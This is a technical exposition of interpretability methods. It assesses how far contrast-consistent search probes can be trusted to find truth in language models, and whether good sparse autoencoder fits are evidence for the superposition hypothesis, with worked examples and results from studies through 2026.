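Unlike the structural probe and the belief-state regression, contrast-consistent search (CCS) has no correct answers to learn from. Researchers train the probe only to satisfy conditions that truth should satisfy, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The resulting probe sometimes separates true statements from false ones. But many features unrelated to truth satisfy the same conditions, so satisfying them is very weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

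### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model knows even when its output is false. A model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, and labels written by people may contain the same ones. CCS uses neither the model's outputs nor labels. It has four steps:

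1. Write out each yes-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but the probe isn't told which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word.
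4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Call the two numbers for a question p⁺ and p⁻.

Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second part, the confidence term, increases as the smaller number rises above zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that detects something both texts share, such as being about animals, returns 1 for both and has a loss of 2.

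The probe classifies the answer to a new question as yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, which means its accuracy can't fall below 50%.

### Accuracy without labels

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model are likely to have the consistency properties of truth, so a direction with these properties is probably related to truth. They tested CCS on ten datasets, including movie reviews, topic classification and commonsense reasoning. The averages below cover five models. Burns and colleagues left out a sixth because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

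| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Main direction of difference within pairs | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that models may have a general representation of truth, and that CCS may approximately find it.

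The method in the third row of the table subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component). It uses neither term of the CCS loss, yet it is only 1.1 points less accurate than CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the pairs rather than from the conditions on truth.

### Why any set of answers satisfies the constraints

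Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the conditions don't single out truth. Take any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

consistency term = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The total loss is the lowest possible, and the probe gives exactly the same answers as the rule.

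Ten yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. All of them give zero loss, but only one set of answers is entirely correct. (The entirely wrong set would also count as a success, because the researchers keep the better of the two scorings.) For example, answering yes only to questions with an even number of letters satisfies the constraints as well as answering truthfully does.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 and 0.2 for a question. Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also rewards outputs near 1, and it stays at 0.01. Reversing any probe's answers to the right questions can therefore produce any desired list of answers without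 changing the loss.

The linearity of the CCS probe is a weak defense of the method when there are only ten questions. A linear probe can't follow every rule, but ten questions give just 20 activations, each with hundreds of entries or more, so some linear probe can almost always get as close as we like to zero loss for 1,022 of the 1,024 possible lists of answers. Subtracting the averages rules out the other two, all yes and all no. The defense is stronger with many thousands of questions, because the probe has only one weight per entry and can't fit most lists.

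Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems don't show that a probe could express an arbitrary rule, or that training would find it. Which rule training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser, and they see no principled reason to expect these to favour truth. The competing features that matter are those already easy to read from the network, so Farquhar and colleagues deliberately introduced some.

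### Planted features

In their main experiments, they trained each kind of probe on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

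Both texts in a pair contained the same added word, so a probe that detected only the word would have violated the consistency condition. A probe with a low loss had to detect a combination, for instance by returning 1 for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana". A linear probe could evidently read this combination from the activations, even though it sounds too contrived for one to find.

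In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of the review from someone called Alice, again randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only track whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer, rather than the opinion itself.

In another experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion on the question at hand, but it included examples in which she misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, although they did relatively well on other topics. The simpler unsupervised methods were mostly right.

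Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still linearly accessible. The unsupervised probes missed them because something else was more prominent. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a sanity check for future methods that involves planting features in this way and scoring the probe against both those features and the truth. A probe that tracks truth should score near 50% on a feature planted at random. They also compared CCS with the method based on the main direction of difference. Their predictions matched more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracies would, which again suggests that the consistency condition adds little.

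### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on LLaMA 30b without planting anything. They used plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
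| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The loss was close to zero in all three layers, but accuracy was close to chance. In the first two rows, the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but these probes had a hidden layer, so they could use other differences between the two groups. This would have been much harder for a linear probe. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and settings, and accuracy never rose above 57%.

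Labels didn't solve the problem either. Probes trained with labels on affirmative statements were 83% accurate on scientific facts in the last layer but only 41% accurate on their negations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) offers a possible explanation. The paper reports that Llama 2 has one direction that separates true statements from false ones and another that separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not". Both directions separate affirmative statements in the same way, so a probe trained only on those could rely on either. The failure on negations wasn't permanent, since the classifier described in *Truth is Universal* distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

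Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no set of coherence conditions can isolate truth. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed add up to 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore seems as coherent as "true".

CCS compares a statement with its own negation, which weakens this example. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. For an obscure truth, it should return 0 for the statement, because few people believe it, and 0 for the negation, because it is false. The consistency term penalises that result, so a dataset with enough obscure truths would count against this rival.

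The beliefs of a person with a firm opinion on every question are a better example. Whatever the person believes, they accept one text in each pair and reject the other. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps the models predict what those people and groups write. Adding more logical constraints wouldn't exclude the beliefs of someone who reasons consistently.

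### Work from 2025 and 2026

The early experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Later work has clarified why CCS works when it does and found the same weakness in newer models.

Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS works well. The full loss gave average accuracies of 87% to 100%. The confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone only 60% to 70%. They found that the confidence term pushes the probe toward directions along which the activations vary widely. When the pairs differ mainly in truth, one of those directions usually separates true from false.

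They replace the loss with a score that needs no random starting point. Let *u* and *v* be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. The score is the average of *u* × *v*, and lower is better. Readings of 3 and −3 contribute −9, while readings of 0.1 and −0.1, which are consistent but too small to mean much, contribute only −0.01. Linear algebra then gives a ranked list of directions. If one stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature, though not necessarily truth.

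On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether an answer described something good or bad, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The ranking showed without labels that there was more than one candidate, but the researchers had to read examples to discover what the top direction tracked. This makes it risky to assume, as *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) does, that a CCS probe's output can be read as "the model's internal estimate of the truth".

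Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated the planted-feature test on Llama 3.1 with solutions to maths problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

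Another test used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and for political leaning. Even with prompts about accuracy, nearly all the methods, including CCS, gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The exceptions were ensembles, which combine many directions. No method was reliable across all the tests.

Some newer methods add a stronger constraint. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can each predict from the others. On a test of common misconceptions and on checking maths solutions, this method did as well as training on correct labels. But it did no better than guessing when poems were secretly judged by whether they mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun.

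*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. The pretrained model serves as a prior that makes some coherent sets of answers more probable than others. The choice among the 1,024 lists then depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining and less on logic.

### What a constraint has to exclude

A probe's satisfying a constraint is evidence that it tracks truth only to the extent that other features violate the constraint. In the earlier Bayesian example, *q* is the probability of a low loss when the probe tracks something else, and Levinstein and Herrmann's results suggest that *q* can be close to 1. When it is, achieving a low loss is far from a severe test. A low loss does rule out features that both texts in a pair share, but not those that researchers are most likely to confuse with truth.

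High accuracy on labelled questions is better evidence. Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes were 99% accurate on statements about which country a city is in, even though they were trained without labels. This is good evidence that truth was the most prominent contrast in the training pairs. It doesn't show that the same training would find truth in pairs that differ in other ways.

Labels can also rule out alternatives to the truth that the consistency condition can't, such as Alice's opinions. If her opinions on ten yes-or-no questions are random, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all the correct answers, so a few labels are enough to tell them from the truth. But labels can't distinguish the truth from the labelers' beliefs, because those beliefs match every label. CCS was meant for questions that people get wrong or can't answer, and on those questions neither its constraints nor human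 labels can rule out the labelers' beliefs.

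## Does a good sparse fit support the superposition hypothesis?

If the superposition hypothesis is true, a sparse autoencoder should be able to rebuild a layer's activations from a few latents at a time. Autoencoders often do this well, and language models can describe many of the latents. Neither result is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because researchers have obtained similar results with dictionaries that miss nearly all the true features and with untrained networks. Toy networks and mathematics provide better reasons to expect superposition.

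### Why a network would use superposition

In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so they could see directly where training put them. Such a network combines the feature strengths, along directions v₁, v₂ and so on, into a shorter activation *a*, then has to read each one back:

readout of feature *i* = ReLU(vᵢ·a + b)

Training sets the directions and the constant *b*.

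ReLU can remove the interference caused by overlapping directions. In the pentagon, the five vectors have length 1.2 and *b* is −0.44. If only feature 1 is on, with a strength of 1, then vᵢ·a is 1.44 for feature 1, 0.44 for its two neighbours and −1.16 for the other two. Adding *b* and replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four, which is exactly right. But if features 1 and 3 are both on, the output is wrongly 0 for both, and 0.45 for feature 2, which is off. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely on together.

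*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a version of this for a nearly identical network that uses an odd power, such as cubing, instead of ReLU. The paper measures how far a network can reduce the squared error below that of always outputting zero. Let *d* be the number of dimensions and *p* the probability that a feature is active. If the stored features have perpendicular directions, the best reduction is proportional to p × d. A network with a purely linear readout does no better with any arrangement of directions. With cubing and overlapping directions, the best reduction is proportional to p × d³, provided that *p* is below about 1/d³ and there are more than d³ features. With ten dimensions, this reduction is about 100 times larger, ignoring constants.

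These results make superposition plausible in real networks, but they depend on the assumptions that the data consist of many sparse features and that the network gains by keeping all of them. Nobody can check directly whether these assumptions hold for a language model, because there is no list of its features.

### Whether sparse coding can recover the features

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts its case for using sparse coding to find a network's features from a theorem about identifiability, which means that the data and training leave only one solution, up to harmless changes. The theorem assumes that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generate the data in a certain clustered way, and that a network learns to classify the data as well as possible. Under these assumptions, the network's activations are a linear function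 of the hidden variables, even though both the network and the process that generates the data are nonlinear.

The next step uses compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If *K* of *N* features are active, a layer can preserve them when its number of dimensions *M* satisfies, up to a constant factor,

M > K ln(N/K)

The formula behind the earlier estimate of 920 dimensions assumes that the directions are known. Sparse coding can often learn them from the activations, though it doesn't determine the order or scale of the features. Klindt and colleagues propose checking the result by how interpretable the recovered units are. They assume that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures.

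They also offer some evidence for linearity that doesn't depend on sparse coding. They gave an image model a photograph of a dog, one of a cat and one of both animals. The activations for the dog and the cat added up to something close to the activation for the photograph of both. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations (p < 0.00001) but not in the pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is a real test because additivity could have failed, though it is a small one. It tests only linearity, because activations can add up this way whether a layer holds more features than dimensions or fewer.

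The argument for recovery, by contrast, assumes what a sparse autoencoder would have to show. *If* activations are sparse sums of feature directions, sparse coding can find the directions. In the earlier Bayesian example, this is a reason to expect a good fit when the hypothesis is true, but it gives no information about *q*, the probability of a good fit when the hypothesis is false.

The two mathematical steps are also not fully compatible. The identifiability theorem requires as many dimensions as hidden variables, but under the superposition hypothesis there are fewer dimensions than variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. Sparse autoencoders could also miss features that other sparse coding methods might recover from the same activations. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an autoencoder's simple encoder can't match the best possible recovery.

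### Why counting latents is not evidence

The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so an autoencoder having more latents than the layer has dimensions does not show that the layer is in superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 73,728 latents in its main experiments. The ratio of 32 to 1 was a setting, and it would have been the same for any activations.

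Counting only the latents that ever become active doesn't help much. In the fully trained autoencoders, about 0.1% of latents were practically never active. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the dictionary at random directions, the share was still only 0.5%. More than 73,000 random vectors were therefore active at least occasionally, although none had been fitted to a feature.

### Artificial data with known features

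Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a good fit means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

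In the simplest version, all features were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. The TopK design found 99.9%. The test was demanding because K ln(N/K) was about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. But TopK's success shows that the directions could be recovered, so the other three designs had fit the data fairly well with the wrong dictionary.

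In a more realistic version, some features were active on about 6% of samples and others on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the failure look larger than it would if features were weighted by how often they occur. Given how the frequencies were drawn, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 59% of feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The autoencoders had learned much of what was common in the data and missed most of what was rare. Missing rare features may be more serious than missing common ones for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

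The result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) is harder to explain away. Plascencia stored N = 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about K = 8 active at once, so K ln(N/K) is about 28, well below 64. None of 200 autoencoders found all the features, and on average they matched at most 3.6% of them in any setting. A typical feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest latent, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. The reconstruction error was still only around 0.1% of the signal or less.

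Training one group for twice as long changed almost nothing. Plascencia also trained 3,300 autoencoders with a more common procedure. None of these found the full list either, though 1,100 of them couldn't have because they had only 128 latents.

However, these fits were hardly sparse. The autoencoders used a penalty on the coefficients rather than a fixed limit, and the share of latents they activated was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. At least 75 latents were active in every setting, although some were probably only barely active. Near-perfect reconstruction is easy with more active vectors than the 64 dimensions. The study therefore gives strong reason to distrust reconstruction error reported alone, but less reason to distrust autoencoders that reconstruct well with few active latents.

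The superposition hypothesis was true in both studies because the researchers built the data that way. The experiments therefore undermine only the inference that a good fit means the dictionary is right. To find out how often a good fit occurs when the hypothesis is false, researchers need data without sparse features.

### Networks with random weights

Networks with random weights can serve as a null model for sparse autoencoders as well as for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions:

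- the trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- a control that used the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise each time the token occurred.

For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model read texts on which the latent was active and wrote a description of the latent. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the latent was active. The resulting auto-interpretability score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

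In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. On reconstruction measures, the randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control. A sparse autoencoder on a network with random weights could thus produce latents about as easy to describe as those from a trained network.

The trained and randomised models had different latents, though. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise.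 Many of their latents seem to have been detectors for one or a few tokens, which are easy to describe.

Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction either, because it was also high for the noise control, where latents were active on many tokens for no describable reason. The trained model stood out because its latents were active on many tokens and could still be described.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores separated the two when the networks had a single layer. That is compatible with the Pythia results, in which random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues,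 who cite both studies, suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are sparse. A word like "serendipitous" seldom appears, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

### Superposition in the data or made by the network

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the good fits on random networks, with very different consequences for the superposition hypothesis.

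The input may already be in superposition. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own vector, and only one of them occurs at each position. Before the first layer has done anything, the activation is therefore already a sparse sum of vectors from a list much longer than the number of dimensions. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* keeps this form and changes only the directions:

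W(x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …) = x₁(Wv₁) + x₂(Wv₂) + …

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in a small simulation by Heap and colleagues the sparse structure survived those too.

If this explanation is right, the autoencoder's fit on the random network is correct, since the network does contain sparse directions. The random network is then a null model for learning but not for sparse linear structure. Its good scores are consistent with the superposition hypothesis, but they count against a stronger conclusion that people often draw from such scores, that the latents are concepts the network has learned.

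Alternatively, random layers may turn inputs that aren't sparse into activations that look sparse. To test this, Heap and colleagues built artificial data from known sparse features and compared it with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both through a small network with random weights and trained autoencoders on the inputs and on the outputs. On the inputs, the autoencoders needed much less activity to reach a given explained variance for the sparse-feature data than for the noise. This difference nearly disappeared on the outputs because the noise had become easier to fit.

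This experiment comes closest to estimating *q* for the sparse linear form itself. A good sparse fit was a useful sign of sparse features on the inputs, but a poor one after only two random layers. Heap and colleagues also compared real word vectors with matched noise and found a smaller difference than in the artificial data. They leave open which explanation matters more for the random Pythia models. Until someone settles this, a good fit on a trained model is hard to interpret, since it may come from the vocabulary, the architecture or learned features.

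### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the dictionary vectors stayed at their random starting directions while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the encoder's vectors stayed random, which largely fixed when each latent could be active. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let the dictionary vectors move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting directions at 0.8 or more.

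The paper's headline is that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The reconstruction scores, 0.79 against 0.85, are also close. But each comparison uses whichever baseline did best on that measure. The full results for the BatchTopK design, with 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, look less even:

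| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

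No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every test. With the JumpReLU design, the better frozen decoder reached an explained variance of only 0.58, against 0.85 after full training. Its random vectors came from the directions in which the activations vary most, and uniformly random vectors reached only 0.46. Across all the networks, layers and designs tested, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single latents and 20 of 30 for editing.

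The soft-frozen decoder, which produces the most striking numbers, can also learn a good deal. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random vectors to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out close alignment, but latents can still align partially with features, far beyond chance, and the encoder can learn without this constraint.

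Tests with tighter limits partly address this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and single-latent accuracy to 0.64, but the editing score was still 0.68. So the editing score, at least, doesn't require dictionary vectors that closely match features.

Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact, such as the country a city is in, and how well it leaves other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing would leave all the other facts alone. In the tests on Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. Similar scores on that model mostly mean that the edits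 hardly worked, whichever method was used. In the table, where the trained autoencoder scored clearly above 0.5, the frozen decoders' margin above 0.5 was only about a quarter as large.

Concept detection scores are easy to inflate for a different reason. The test uses the latent that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and among 73,728 random directions some will do this fairly well by luck. The earlier search for negation among 4,096 latents had a similar problem, but the correlations here can persist on new text because a random direction can carry real information about sentiment.

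Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and the evidence supports that. Single-latent accuracy and interpretability scores can be high even when the dictionary vectors don't match features. Explained variance is more informative, since fitting the directions raised it from 0.57 to 0.85. But this improvement shows only that the activations have some structure that random directions miss, and that structure could be clusters rather than sparse sums.

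### Measuring superposition with a sparse autoencoder

Some researchers go further and use sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a layer has. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first calculate each latent's share pᵢ of all the activity in the autoencoder. They turn the shares into an effective number of features, *F*, and divide by the number of neurons, *N*:

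F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

ψ = F / N

Four equally active latents count as four features. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. For a layer with two neurons, ψ is 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues take a value above 1 to mean superposition.

The measure relies on part of what it seems to establish. It counts latents, and these correspond to features only if the sparse linear form holds. A value above 1 is also easy to get. If an autoencoder trained on noise spread its activity evenly over its dictionary, *F* would equal the dictionary size, and ψ would equal the ratio of latents to neurons, which the researcher chose.

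Bereska and colleagues looked for this problem by training autoencoders of increasing size on a network with a small, known task. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off with a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. They also tested the measure on 100 toy networks that stored 20 features in five neurons, where its results correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' own weights. The toy networks satisfy the measure's assumptions, so this is good evidence that the measure works when those assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that other networks satisfy them.

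A negative result is more informative, because the tool could have returned a positive one. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. ψ rose toward 1 and stopped there, and with further compression the networks lost accuracy instead of packing in more features. This is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, and in theory superposition doesn't help in that case. A sparse autoencoder can therefore give a negative result even though its dictionary has room for superposition.

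Language models score far above 1 on this measure. In one layer of the smallest Pythia model, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, equivalent to 5,600 effective features, or roughly 11 per neuron. Bereska and colleagues advise against reading such numbers as literal counts because they depend on the autoencoder's settings. They recommend comparing networks under identical settings.

Such comparisons can test claims about superposition without first proving that it exists. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that after this training, the effective number of features fell by up to 60% in image classifiers that had to distinguish ten classes, but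 rose to as much as double in those with only two. The prediction failed as a general rule, but assuming superposition had still produced a claim that the experiment could support or contradict.

### Sparse coding in vision

Sparse coding first became influential in neuroscience, where it had an independent check. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on natural images, with no information about the brain. The vectors it learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which are the patterns of light these cells respond to. Physiologists had measured those receptive fields by recording from individual neurons, without assuming a sparse code.

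The match between the vectors and the recorded cells is much better evidence than the reconstruction of the images, because the assumption of sparsity produced the vectors but did not affect the recordings. The vectors could have reconstructed the images well and still looked nothing like the cells. However, another principle might lead to vectors of the same shape.

Even a sparse fit that is easy to interpret needs such a comparison. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared sparse word vectors with ordinary dense ones. The sparse vectors scored 92% on a test of interpretability and the dense ones 46%, but the two predicted brain scans and human behaviour about equally well.

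For language models, researchers have no equivalent of the recorded cells. They can record every neuron, but single neurons seldom correspond to single features. Chess models come closer, because the rules of the game determine which piece stands on which square, independently of the autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore compare latents with the board, which may help explain why they found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

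## Can a sparse autoencoder reveal that its own assumptions are wrong?

Researchers have no list of a language model's features to compare against, so they have to look for signs of a wrong assumption in the autoencoder itself. Explained variance is a poor test, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly even when they violate one of its assumptions. The dictionary vectors and the differences between autoencoders trained on the same activations can be more informative. But a suspicious pattern may be evidence against the hypothesis that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, against the autoencoder's architecture, or only against how it was trained.

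### What each design can detect

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of encoder determines which concepts an autoencoder can find. They define a latent's receptive field as the set of activations on which the latent is active. A concept gets its own latent only if some receptive field covers the concept's activations and excludes all others. The encoder's formula limits the shapes a receptive field can have.

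With a ReLU encoder, a latent is active wherever w·a + b is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Any half of the line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3, so no latent can be active for the middle concept alone.

With a top-*k* encoder, a latent is active only if its output is among the *k* largest. If we ignore constants, doubling the length of an activation doubles every output and leaves their order unchanged. Whether a latent is active therefore depends only on the activation's direction, and the latent's receptive field is made of wedges with their tips at the origin. The encoder also uses the same number of latents for every activation, however many are needed to represent it.

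| Encoder | Where a latent can be active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that meet at the origin | Concepts differ in angle and fill equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | A region around a stored point | Concepts are far enough apart |

SpaDE, the researchers' own design, measures the activation's distance from each of a list of learned points and gives a few of the nearest points positive coefficients that add up to 1.

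Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters in a plane, treating each cluster as a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 only if a latent is active on all of a concept and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others. On a cluster nearer the origin that no line could separate, those latents never scored above 0.5, the score of a latent that is active on all of that cluster and two others of the same size. TopK did only moderately well on both clusters, while SpaDE reached 1 on both.

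In another experiment, five clusters filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster filled. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and mostly explained more than 80% of the variance. On DINOv2 activations for images from ten classes, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores, including perfect scores for French horns and petrol pumps.

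The F1 scores depend on calling each cluster a concept, which favors a design that looks for nearby points. But three clusters at different distances along one direction could also be a single feature at three strengths, which one latent would correctly describe with three sizes of coefficient. The low F1 scores are therefore evidence against using ReLU latents to detect labelled categories, not against the linear representation hypothesis. Hindupur and colleagues also knew the labels. Without them, a researcher might not notice the failure on the inseparable cluster, because an autoencoder can reconstruct points in a plane well without separating them. The mismatch in dimensions is easier to notice because TopK's error was larger for clusters that filled more dimensions.

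### Seven weekdays on a circle

An invented example shows how a perfect sparse fit can give no sign of a feature's shape. Suppose that a layer represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, with each day about 51.4 degrees further round than the day before:

a = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), with j = 0 for Monday and 6 for Sunday

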